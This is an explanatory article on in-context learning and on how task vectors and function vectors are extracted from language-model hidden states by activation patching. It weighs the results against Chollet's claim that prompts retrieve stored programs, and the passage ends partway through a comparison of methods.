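# Function Vectors, Task Vectors and the Claim That Language Models Run Stored Programs

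## In-context learning and how a model's internal states are tested

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. If a text opens with a few examples of a task, the model will often continue doing the task. Two groups of researchers found that, for many simple tasks, a single list of numbers from inside the model could replace the examples. When they put the list into a run of the model that contained no examples, the model still did the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, called the list a task vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built theirs differently and called it a function vector. Both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model computes by studying its parts.

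### Learning from a prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from demonstrations in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). For example, a capable model continues the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, big →" with "small", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. Here "hot → cold" and "up → down" are the demonstrations, and "big" is the query, the input for which the model has to find the output.

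Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this ability on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. The usual way to teach a model a task had been fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples, which changes its weights. GPT-3 typically got between 10 and 100 demonstrations and no further training. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as fitted in the prompt. On some other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, it did little better than chance even with demonstrations. Larger models often gained more from demonstrations.

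GPT-3's runs without demonstrations still included an instruction in plain English. The zero-shot prompts in the vector experiments usually contain only the query and an arrow, such as "big →", which tells the model little about the task. Todd and colleagues gave such prompts from six tasks to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, using only queries that it answered correctly after ten demonstrations. It got 5.5% of them right. Because this baseline is so low, chance is a poor explanation if a change inside the model makes it start producing opposites after "big →" alone.

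### Layers, hidden states and attention heads

GPT-3 and the models that the two groups studied are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Llama 3.1 splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises that list in a series of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J and 80 in the largest Llama 2 model. The list for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

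Todd and colleagues write the revision that one layer makes as a sum:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + (aₗ₁ + aₗ₂ + … + aₗⱼ)

Here hₗ is the token's hidden state after layer l, and hₗ₋₁ is its state one layer earlier. Each a is one attention head's contribution, and m is the contribution of the layer's feed-forward block.

An attention head moves information between tokens. It assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one, takes a transformed copy of part of each one's hidden state, and adds the weighted total to the current token's state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that a head computes separately which tokens to copy from and what to copy. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, 448 in all. The feed-forward block transforms each token's state separately, including the information that heads have added to it.

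Each part of the model adds its output to a running total, the hidden state, so a contribution stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Function vectors depend on this property, which lets researchers isolate a single head's output, average it over many prompts, or add it to a hidden state where it did not occur.

In the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, big →", the last token is an arrow. Its state, a list of numbers, reflects only the arrow itself at the start. By the last layer, that state has to yield "small" when the output layer turns it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Attention heads can copy only from the current token and earlier ones, so the last arrow is the only token whose state can draw on the whole prompt. That state needs information about "big" and information that depends on the earlier pairs. Most task vector experiments look at this token.

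The model may never form a compact record of the task. Attention heads in every layer have access to both the demonstrations and the query. As Hendel and colleagues point out, the model could in principle use something like a nearest-neighbour method, comparing the query with the individual examples right up to the end. There would then be no separate "opposites" signal anywhere in the model. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a signal exists.

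### From reading a state to changing it

The logit lens reads a hidden state as a list of likely words by passing it to the model's output layer, skipping the layers in between. Its readings are rough. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) showed that the logit lens systematically favours some words until the very end of the network. Later layers may also overwrite a top-ranked word or use information that never appears as a word.

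The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) groups the logit lens with probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict some property of the text from a hidden state. Both methods find correlations. For example, a probe that always distinguishes antonym prompts from French translation prompts might be detecting a trace of the French words in the demonstrations. If the later layers don't use that trace, removing it would not change the model's behavior.

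Patching avoids this problem by changing the state and watching the output. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token replace the hidden state with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

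The demonstration used the hidden state at the token "Tower" after layer 20. The logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for that state, which on its own proves little. Copying the state into the Colosseum run at the same layer changed the model's answer to "Paris". The original and patched Colosseum runs differ only in that state and in what the model computed from it, so the state caused the change.

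What a patch reveals depends on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with a sentence about where the Colosseum is. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with which building it is. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence finds the parts that track the language. Swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" finds the parts that select which fact to recall. Patching cannot detect anything the two prompts share. Setting a state to zero is much less precise, because it removes everything the state carried.

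Unlike a full prompt, a bare "big →" gives neither the rule nor any hint that the answer should be a single English adjective. Todd and colleagues therefore also used shuffled prompts, which keep the format but remove the rule by pairing each input with a random output. GPT-J got 39.1% of queries right after shuffled demonstrations, compared with 5.5% with none. Demonstrations evidently also show what kind of answer is wanted, so a state that improves a zero-shot prompt may carry that information as well as the rule.

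In their simplest experiment with a task, they averaged the hidden state of the last token at layer 12 of GPT-J over many antonym prompts. They then added this average to the last token's state in zero-shot prompts, which held only a new query. (Strict patching would replace the old state instead of adding to it, but the logic is the same.) The model produced the right opposite 24.3% of the time. This is far from reliable, but it is hard to explain unless the averaged state carried something about antonyms that the rest of the model could use.

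### What a patch can establish

Patching can be done in two directions, which can give different results. Copying a state from a working run into a failing one tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from a failing run into a working one tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a behaviour that needs two components, A and B, together. Restoring A alone in the failing run does nothing, although A matters. If either component is enough by itself, breaking A in the working run does nothing, because B still produces the behaviour. Researchers have found backup heads in real models that become active when others fail, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

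Inserting a task vector into a zero-shot prompt tests whether the vector is sufficient to make the model perform the task. Testing whether the model relies on the same vector when the prompt contains demonstrations requires a different experiment. The insertion also does not show how the vector was formed, since a state taken from a middle layer already includes the results of all earlier layers.

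*Agentic Large Language Models* describes patching as a route to "rigorous causal proof". That description fits the narrow claim that this change, in this run, altered this output, but it is too strong when researchers rank components by importance. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) analysed the standard measure mathematically and found that a component's score also includes interactions, meaning how much its effect depends on the state of other components. They tested this on the well-studied mechanism that GPT-2, an older and smaller OpenAI model, uses to pick the right name to finish sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Components whose importance depended on others were either missed or scored as more important than they were. This matters particularly for function vectors, because Todd and colleagues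 choose the heads that go into one by scoring each head separately.

Patching results also show only what happens on the prompts that researchers tried. Since patching requires access to a model's internals, the experiments use models whose weights are public. Hendel and colleagues worked with models of 2.8 to 30 billion weights, and Todd and colleagues with models of 6 to 70 billion, all smaller than the 2020 model GPT-3.

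### The other "task vectors"

The name "task vector" has an older meaning, and both are in use. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted the original weights from the new ones:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pre-trained)

Their task vector τ therefore has as many entries as the model has weights. Adding it to the original weights θ, scaled by a number λ, gives an edited model with weights θ + λτ, which is the fine-tuned model when λ = 1. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of its outputs that a classifier rated toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. Adding the vectors for two image-classification tasks to one model gave, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models.

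Hendel and colleagues knowingly reused Ilharco's term "task vector". They say in a footnote that the motivation is similar, but that their vectors lie in the space of activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt), whereas Ilharco's lie in the space of weights. In practice the two have little in common. Making a weight-space vector takes a round of fine-tuning, and adding it changes how the model handles every later prompt. An activation vector comes from ordinary runs on prompts with demonstrations, has no more entries than a single hidden state, and affects only the runs into which someone inserts it. Work on merging models, such as *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025), still uses the older sense, so the phrase can have either meaning elsewhere. From here on, "task vector" always refers to activations.

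### An old ambiguity

Brown and colleagues chose terms that stay neutral on whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the demonstrations in its prompt or recognises one from its training, and they listed this ambiguity among the limitations of their work. They saw the possibilities as a spectrum, on which different tasks might fall at different points. Translation must come from training, since a handful of examples could not teach a language. Unscrambling words seemed more likely to be learned from the prompt. When they searched the training data for overlap with their reversed-word and anagram tests, which included turning "alaok" into "koala", the matches were mostly palindromes and trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak". But the training data could still have contained many similar puzzles.

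*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recalls that earlier systems' poor performance at learning from a few examples was once used as evidence that people learn by quickly building models of a situation, whereas machines only recognised patterns. Language models now do well on such tests, but in-context learning can also be described as a form of pattern completion, so the scores alone do not show whether a language model is building a model of the situation or only recognising patterns. Task vectors offer a way to examine what happens inside the model. If a single list of numbers is enough to make it give opposites, that list might work as a pointer to a routine stored in training, or it might be the result of an inference the model has just made from the examples.

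## The claim that a prompt retrieves a stored program

In his essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, François Chollet compared a language model to a database of programs and a prompt to a query that fetches one of them. Chollet is an AI researcher who created ARC, a set of puzzles that test whether a machine can handle unfamiliar problems. He published the essay on 9 October 2023, about two weeks before the first function vector papers came out. The rival to this stored-program reading is the general-computation reading, in which the model works out the task from the prompt and carries it out with abstract operations that it can reuse elsewhere.

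Chollet's essay contains no experiments on hidden states, so using function vectors as evidence for or against its claims requires an inference. Todd and colleagues make that inference tempting by comparing their vectors with references to functions in a computer program.

### From word arithmetic to vector programs

Chollet starts with word2vec, a 2013 system from Google. It gave each word a vector, which places the word as a point in space, and training pulled together the vectors of words that often occur near each other. Mikolov and colleagues, who built it, found that the resulting space also supported a kind of arithmetic:

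V(king) − V(man) + V(woman) ≈ V(queen)

Adding the "gender vector" V(woman) − V(man) to the vector of a male noun gives a point close to the vector of its female equivalent. Other vectors turn singulars into plurals, or wild animals into the closest pet, although nobody trained the system to do any of this.

All of these operations have the form f(x) = x + v, with the same v for every word. Chollet argues that a transformer learns in much the same way, by placing related tokens close together, but that its many layers let it learn very complicated non-linear functions that map the space of token vectors onto itself. He calls these functions vector programs. One of his examples rewrites a poem in the style of Shakespeare. He says a large model contains millions of such programs, though he gives no basis for the figure.

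Much of the argument depends on Chollet's view that the space is continuous, so that a small move changes the meaning only a little, and interpolative, so that the point halfway between two others has an intermediate meaning. He traces both properties to attention, which builds each new vector as a weighted combination of earlier ones. In his workshop slides, *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI* (2023), he called them guaranteed "by construction".

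The architecture does not guarantee that the midpoint between two states means anything. Attention heads combine transformed copies of earlier states, and the feed-forward blocks are non-linear. Each step is mathematically continuous, but the output can still change sharply over a short distance. Experiments are needed to find out whether the midpoint between two tasks is itself a task.

### The prompt as a query

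Chollet describes a language model as a database whose contents lie on a continuous surface instead of in separate entries, so a query can land between stored items and return something that nobody put there. The result may be a sensible answer to a new question or a hallucination. In his account the model stores programs as well as facts, and he suspects that it is mainly a database of programs.

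On this view, a prompt consists of a program key and its inputs. In the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", followed by a poem, the key is the instruction to rewrite something in a given style, and the inputs are "Shakespeare" and the poem. The key picks out a location among the programs, and the model runs whatever program is stored there.

This example uses an instruction, but the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, big →" has none, so the demonstrations would have to serve as the key, with "big" as the input. A task vector would then be a compact form of the key, and the program would be in the weights of the later layers. So a function vector is not a vector program in Chollet's sense. Adding it to a hidden state is the same simple x + v operation as in word2vec, and the later layers do the complicated processing of the sum.

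It is also unclear which parts of a prompt belong to the key and which are inputs. Chollet counts "Shakespeare" as an input, which makes the program a general one for imitating any author. The name could equally be part of the key, in which case the model has one program for Shakespeare and a separate one for Dickens. Both descriptions fit the same prompt and output, but the general program already looks a lot like abstract, reusable computation. The same ambiguity applies to a vector that makes a model name capital cities. It might select a country-to-capital program, or it might set "capital" as the relation in a general lookup routine.

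### Would a model that understood need prompt engineering?

Prompt engineering means trying different wordings until the model does a task well. Chollet thinks the need for it shows that models do not understand requests. In his view, changing "rewrite" to "rephrase", or adding "think step by step", does not change how much information the prompt gives about the task, so a model that understood the request would do equally well with either wording. Because performance does vary, he concludes that each wording must fetch a slightly different program.

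One weak point in the argument is its assumption that understanding makes wording irrelevant. People understand survey questions, but their answers still change when pollsters reword them. Some sensitivity to phrasing is therefore compatible with understanding, and the argument needs a claim about how much would be incompatible with it.

Some of his examples also change the request. The word "lyrically" in one variant, "Lyrically rephrase this text in the style of x", asks for something extra. "Think step by step" keeps the task the same but asks for a different way of working. A model that follows this instruction writes out intermediate results, which it can use when it produces the answer. This extra computation may improve the answer, just as a student may do better by showing their working.

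Phrasing effects do not show whether a model looks up a stored program or infers the task from the prompt. A model that infers the task can get it slightly wrong, and odd wording makes this more likely. A lookup system that treated synonyms as identical would be unaffected by rewording that swaps one synonym for another, even though it understood nothing.

In the workshop slides, Chollet made the stronger claim that for any model and any query that works, some equivalent rephrasing that a person would easily understand will make the model fail. This is close to impossible to refute, because even after a thousand rephrasings work, another might fail. It is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since it would be true even of a model that handled 99.9% of rephrasings correctly.

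The argument would also hold if users stopped adjusting their prompts. Chollet expected prompt engineering to stay critical but become automatic, according to The Decoder's *Prompt engineering in LLMs is finding the right vector program*, which covers his thread of 3 October 2023. An automatic search would hide the sensitivity from users without removing it.

### How Chollet restated the view

The slides also contain a bolder hypothesis, that a language model's performance depends purely on how familiar a task is and not at all on how complex it is. Chollet separated fetching a learned function from solving a new problem on the spot, and illustrated the difference with a ladder of short Python programs:

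- A function that returns 4 for "two plus two" and can do nothing else.
- A function that holds a list of answers for "two plus x", one of them wrong.
- A real addition routine, which works for numbers it has never met.
- A function that takes some examples and returns a new program that fits them.
- The same function, working from very few examples.

He ranked language models below the level at which a function writes new programs, and called reaching that level a move "from program fetching to actual programming".

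A stored program can be quite general. An addition routine, for example, works on any numbers, so a model's success on new inputs is not evidence against the claim that it retrieves a stored program, though its success on new tasks might be.

One of Chollet's examples of patchy generalisation was GPT-4's 59% accuracy at multiplying three-digit numbers. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so the model is unlikely to have memorised most of the products, but a correct stored routine would have scored close to 100%. GPT-4 was using some approximate method, which could have been an inexact stored program or a general procedure that sometimes makes mistakes.

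Chollet's main evidence was ARC, the first version of which is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This has the form of a prompt with demonstrations, but people wrote each puzzle to follow its own rule so that nobody could prepare for it. In 2023 Chollet put the best language models at roughly 5 to 10% with direct prompting, against more than 80% for humans. He asked whether the models' score came from crude reasoning, which might scale up, or from memorised patterns.

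OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, led Chollet to revise his view in December 2024. It scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5%. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, Chollet still described ordinary language models as repositories of vector programs that "memorize, fetch, apply", and said that this method cannot adapt to novelty. He argued that adapting takes a stock of reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a new program, and that the older models had the functions but couldn't recombine them.

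He thought that o3 did the recombining by searching through possible chains of thought, the written reasoning steps that lead to an answer. In his view, each chain is a program in plain language that the model writes and then carries out, though he said he was speculating about how o3 works. OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

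In his analysis of o3, Chollet narrowed the claim. He allowed that a system could build new programs over a long stretch of reasoning, but still said that models struggle with novelty when they generate a single answer without such a search. Most vector experiments involve no such search. Researchers take a state from one pass over a short prompt and look at the next few tokens, so o3's success does not bear on these experiments directly.

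Chollet kept to this position in 2025. In a quotation that Simon Willison posted on his blog that January, he said that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning something beyond memorised skill, but gives little indication of how much. In a talk reported in The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. The abstract of another talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), opens with the claim that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

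The most detailed recent version of the claim is in *ARC Prize 2025*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026). They concede that reasoning systems can adapt to tasks "somewhat removed" from what they know, as long as the underlying model has a grounding in the wider domain. But they say the performance of these systems is "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", and that human reasoning has no such limit.

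Chollet and colleagues also suspect that benchmark material has got into the models' training data. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on a puzzle, its reasoning named the colours that ARC assigns to the digits 3 and 6 (green and magenta), though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model must have seen a lot of ARC material in training, but the researchers say they cannot measure how much this raised its score.

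The same report describes CompressARC, a system with only 76,000 weights. It starts from random weights on each puzzle, fits them to that puzzle alone, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Because it has no prior training, it cannot be retrieving programs learned there, so a correct answer to an ARC puzzle does not by itself show whether a system retrieved a stored program.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September 2026 that the model scored 62.7% on the newest version of the benchmark with standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between steps. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* reported that a successor had reached 100%.

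ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. This is hard to describe as retrieving a stored program for each game, though the model could have learned to write down rules in training. Outside researchers cannot check this by patching, because the process spans long stretches of reasoning and the model's weights are not public.

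### Older versions of the idea

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that demonstrations often serve to locate a task that GPT-3 has already learned. They showed that a well-written prompt with no demonstrations could outperform one that had them, which would be unexpected if the demonstrations were teaching the task.

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave a mathematical version. Suppose that every training document has a hidden concept, such as its topic or format, which the model must guess in order to predict the next word well. At test time the model treats the demonstrations as one more document and guesses the concept they share. In simplified form:

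p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | query, c) × p(c | prompt)

The sum runs over the concepts c found in training, and p(c | prompt) is the probability that the prompt belongs to concept c. For "hot → cold, up → down, big →", the demonstrations raise the probability of "opposites" until it dominates the sum, which makes "small" the most probable next word.

The formula combines parts of both readings. The list of concepts comes from training, as Chollet would expect, but the weighing of evidence is a general operation that works for any concept on the list. When a prompt is ambiguous and two concepts are equally likely, the formula averages their predictions, so the model might answer "small" half the time and "grand", French for "big", the other half. Chollet's interpolation would instead give a single program between the two.

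### Working the task out from the examples

The strongest support for general computation comes from experiments in which the task cannot have been in the training data. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch on sequences of number pairs. Each sequence followed the rule y = w · x, with its own randomly drawn weights w. They then gave the trained model pairs generated with a new w and had it predict y for a new x. It did about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a line. Random draws practically never repeat, so the model had not seen that w in training and must have estimated it from the pairs.

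In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer's layers can carry out known methods for fitting linear rules, including gradient descent, which improves an estimate in small steps. They also found that the predictions of trained transformers closely matched those of these methods. This evidence suggests that a transformer can contain a learning procedure that uses the demonstrations as its data.

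A defender of stored programs could fairly reply that the model did store a program, "fit a line to these pairs", and that w is just something the program computes from its input. But if a stored program can be a learning procedure, the stored-program claim is compatible with anything a trained network does, because all of it comes from the weights. The claim is definite only if it keeps the restriction from Chollet's slides that models mostly hold programs for particular tasks and cannot produce one for a task that was missing from training.

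The experiments on linear rules have limits too. Garg and colleagues trained their models only on such problems, whereas GPT-J learned from ordinary text, with no attempt to teach it to learn from examples. Many everyday tasks, such as translation, require stored facts whichever explanation is right.

So both sides accept that models store knowledge, but they disagree about whether the routine that uses it is task retrieval or task learning. Task retrieval means identifying which training task a prompt belongs to and predicting accordingly, while task learning means working out a task that was not in the training data. A model could do both, and the spectrum Brown and colleagues described allows for that.

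### What each reading predicts about vectors

Chollet's essay and the work on linear rules both predate the function vector papers, so the predictions below are inferred from the two positions. They use the restricted form of the stored-program reading.

If a vector is a key to a stored program, it can only select a program the model already has, so it should never let the model do something that a good prompt could not. Under the general-computation reading, a vector also cannot make up for a missing operation or fact, but it can specify a combination of the model's existing operations that the model was not trained on.

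Chollet's hypothesis about familiarity contrasts most sharply with the general-computation reading in its predictions about new tasks and compression. Under his hypothesis, a common task should fit into one vector however intricate it is, because the vector only has to identify the task. On the general-computation reading, the vector must carry whatever the later layers need, so tasks with many steps or details should be hard to compress even if they are common. Rare tasks are often complicated too, so an experiment has to separate rarity from complexity before its result can support either view.

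| Question | Stored-program reading | General-computation reading | Where both predict the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a vector add an ability that the model lacks? | No. It selects a program that training left in the weights, or one lying between several. | Not if an operation or fact is missing. It may trigger a new combination of operations that the model has. | A vector cannot supply missing knowledge. |
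| What happens when vectors are mixed? | The mixture gives an in-between program, with behaviour partway between the two tasks. | Vectors for separate parts of a task combine, so that the model does both parts. A plain midpoint need not mean anything. | Mixing closely related tasks can give sensible results. |
| What happens on new tasks? | The model falls back on the nearest familiar task or a blend, and does worse the further the task lies from training. | The model succeeds if its operations are enough, and does worse as the task gets more complex. | Success near the training data, and failure on tasks that are both strange and complex. |
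| Which tasks resist compression into one vector? | Tasks that were rare or absent in training. | Tasks that need several intermediate results or many details from the examples, even common ones. | Arbitrary new pairings, such as made-up code words, which are both unfamiliar and full of detail. |

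## How a task vector or function vector is extracted

The two 2023 papers extract their vectors in different ways. Hendel and colleagues save the whole hidden state of one token and use it to overwrite another token's hidden state. Todd and colleagues find the attention heads that matter most, sum their outputs, and add the result to a hidden state.

### Overwriting a hidden state

In statistics, learning often means using data to pick one function from a family. To fit a line y = θ · x, a program uses the data to choose θ, and from then on it needs only θ and a new x to make a prediction. Hendel and colleagues asked whether a language model treats its demonstrations the same way. If S is the set of demonstrations, x is the query and T(S, x) is the model's output for the full prompt, their hypothesis is:

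T(S, x) = f(x; θ(S))

"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" proposes that the first L layers of the model turn the demonstrations S into a vector θ(S) without using the query, and that the remaining layers, f, apply that vector to the query without using the demonstrations. It takes θ(S) to be the hidden state of the final arrow after layer L.

An ordinary run does not keep these parts separate. In the first L layers, the arrow's attention heads can read the query, so the saved state might already contain a half-finished answer. In the later layers they can still read the demonstrations, so the model might not need θ(S) at all. The procedure closes both gaps:

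1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query. In the paper's example, the demonstrations are "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green", and the dummy query is "Plum". Save the arrow's hidden state after layer L.
2. Run the model on the real query and an arrow only, "Corn →". After layer L, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model now produces "Yellow", the saved state cannot have held the answer, because the first run never mentioned corn. The later layers cannot have used the demonstrations either, because the second run contains none. The patch also erases any information about corn in the arrow's state, so the later layers must get it from the token "Corn" itself. Hendel and colleagues first considered a simpler design that blocked attention to the query and used no dummy query, but it performed poorly.

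*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* chose the layer L by trying each layer on a development set and keeping the best one, which was a similar middle layer in models of quite different depth.

"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested the procedure on seven models and 18 tasks, all with one-token answers. The tasks covered letters and lists (such as finding the next letter of the alphabet), translation, grammar and word meaning, and facts such as capital cities. On average, the vector kept around 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor a vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

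Those averages cover a wide range. On antonyms, LLaMA 13B scored 19% with the query alone, 74% with the vector and 80% with demonstrations. On English-to-Spanish translation, the smallest model, Pythia 2.8B, scored 10%, 26% and 76%, so the vector recovered little of the gain from the demonstrations. On the next-letter task, the vector often did better than the demonstrations, scoring 96% against 76% in Pythia 12B. One possible reason is that the other letters in the demonstrations distracted the model. A better prompt might also have reached 96%, so this doesn't show that a vector can beat every prompt.

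If θ(S) represents the task, it should not depend much on which demonstrations or dummy query produced it. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks.

### When the vector and the demonstrations disagree

In a normal prompt the demonstrations are still present, and later layers might use them instead of the vector. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of one task and patched in a vector from another task with the same kind of input but different outputs.

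| Demonstrations (task A) | Vector (task B) | Accuracy on A, no vector | Accuracy on B, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Letter to upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly performed the task specified by the vector, even though every example in its prompt showed task A. This is evidence against the nearest-neighbour method, which would have continued with task A.

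The result is weaker for the first two pairs, where 22–23% of answers did not fit task B. Hendel and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations may have interfered, which would mean the later layers still use them to some extent. The test also covers only three pairs of simple tasks. It shows which signal mostly determines the answer when both are present, but it does not show that the model would fail at task A without task A's vector.

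### Summing the outputs of attention heads

Todd and colleagues began with a similar idea, the averaged hidden state that gave 24.3% accuracy on antonyms in GPT-J. A hidden state holds everything the earlier layers have written for that token, including much that has nothing to do with the task. To isolate the part that carries the task, they looked only at attention heads, which move information between tokens.

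The procedure is easiest to follow on antonyms. It starts with 2,398 pairs of opposites in which every word is a single token. Each prompt has ten demonstrations and a query, with "Q:" before every input and "A:" before every output, so the last token is a colon instead of an arrow. Todd and colleagues took 100 of these prompts that GPT-J completed correctly and recorded the output of all 448 heads at the final colon. They then averaged each head's output over the prompts:

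āₗⱼ = average of aₗⱼ(p) over the antonym prompts p

Here aₗⱼ(p) is the output of head j in layer l when the model reads prompt p. The result is 448 averages, each a list of 4,096 numbers.

The next step is to find the heads that matter. For this they used the shuffled prompts, such as "hot → slow, up → cold, big →". GPT-J gives the right answer, "small", some probability even here. They ran the same shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its antonym average, and measured how much the probability rose:

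CIE(aₗⱼ) = P(y | shuffled prompt, with aₗⱼ replaced by āₗⱼ) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

Here y is the correct answer, and CIE stands for causal indirect effect. To take made-up numbers, if the probability of "small" rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.06.

A head might matter for antonyms only, or for that one prompt. The average indirect effect (AIE) therefore takes the mean over many shuffled prompts and many tasks:

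AIE(aₗⱼ) = average over tasks of (average of CIE(aₗⱼ) over that task's shuffled prompts)

The GPT-J experiment used 25 shuffled prompts from each of 18 tasks. It included only tasks on which the model, given ten demonstrations, did better than always guessing the most common answer. Patching each of the model's 448 heads separately on every prompt took 201,600 runs.

They kept the ten heads with the highest AIE, about 2% of the total. Most of these are in early-middle layers. Using more than ten helped on some tasks but added little on most. For larger models they kept more heads, roughly in proportion to the total, up to 100 in Llama 2 70B.

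The function vector is the sum of the ten heads' antonym averages:

v = Σ āₗⱼ, over the ten chosen heads

Summing across layers works because every head adds to the same running total. For another task, such as naming capitals, Todd and colleagues used the same ten heads but averaged their outputs over prompts about capitals instead of antonyms.

The last step is to use the vector on a new prompt. GPT-J reads a prompt with only the query "big", and v goes into the colon's hidden state at layer 9, about a third of the way through the model:

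h₉′ = h₉ + v

The remaining layers run as usual and produce an answer. Across the test words, GPT-J gave the right opposite 48.2% of the time, about twice as often as with the averaged hidden state.

### What the scores count

The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, capital cities, English to French, past tense and plurals.

| Model | Query only | Query only, with vector | Shuffled demonstrations | Shuffled demonstrations, with vector |
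|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These scores count only queries that the model already answers correctly after ten demonstrations. If a model gets 60 of 100 queries right with demonstrations, a score of 80% means that the vector recovered 48 of those 60. Todd and colleagues repeated the GPT-J tests without this filter and found similar results, with slight drops on a few tasks. When an answer had several tokens, they checked only the first token.

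The vectors work much better on some tasks than on others. In one set of GPT-J results, accuracy ranged from 19.7% for the past tense to 83.2% for capital cities. On 34 further tasks, accuracy averaged 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vectors had little effect on some tasks that the model could do from demonstrations, such as finding synonyms and judging whether a film review is positive. The vectors also had an effect with other prompt templates and in ordinary sentences.

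For GPT-J, the vector added about 52 percentage points both with and without shuffled demonstrations, so it supplied something that they did not.

### Which of the two works better?

Replacing a hidden state and adding a vector to it sound like different operations, but the first is a special case of the second. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, write the method of Hendel and colleagues as adding a difference:

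θ = h(with demonstrations) − h(query only)

Adding θ to h(query only) gives h(with demonstrations), so it has the same effect as the patch. The two 2023 methods therefore differ mainly in the vector they add. The task vector method adds the whole difference between the two states, while the function vector method adds only the averaged output of selected heads.

Todd and colleagues report that their vector beat the averaged hidden state by 57.5% to 9.5% in GPT-J. This comparison is not a fair test of the method of Hendel and colleagues, because it adds the averaged state to the existing hidden state instead of replacing it. A hidden state contains a lot that any prompt would produce, and adding this a second time may disturb the later layers.

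Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) compare the two methods more directly in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They tested both on eight text-classification datasets, for tasks such as sorting news stories by topic, with 30 demonstrations. They also tested two later methods: State Vector, which works with attention heads, and I2CL, which combines the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The table shows the average accuracy of these methods and their own, Linear Task Vector, on two of their five models.

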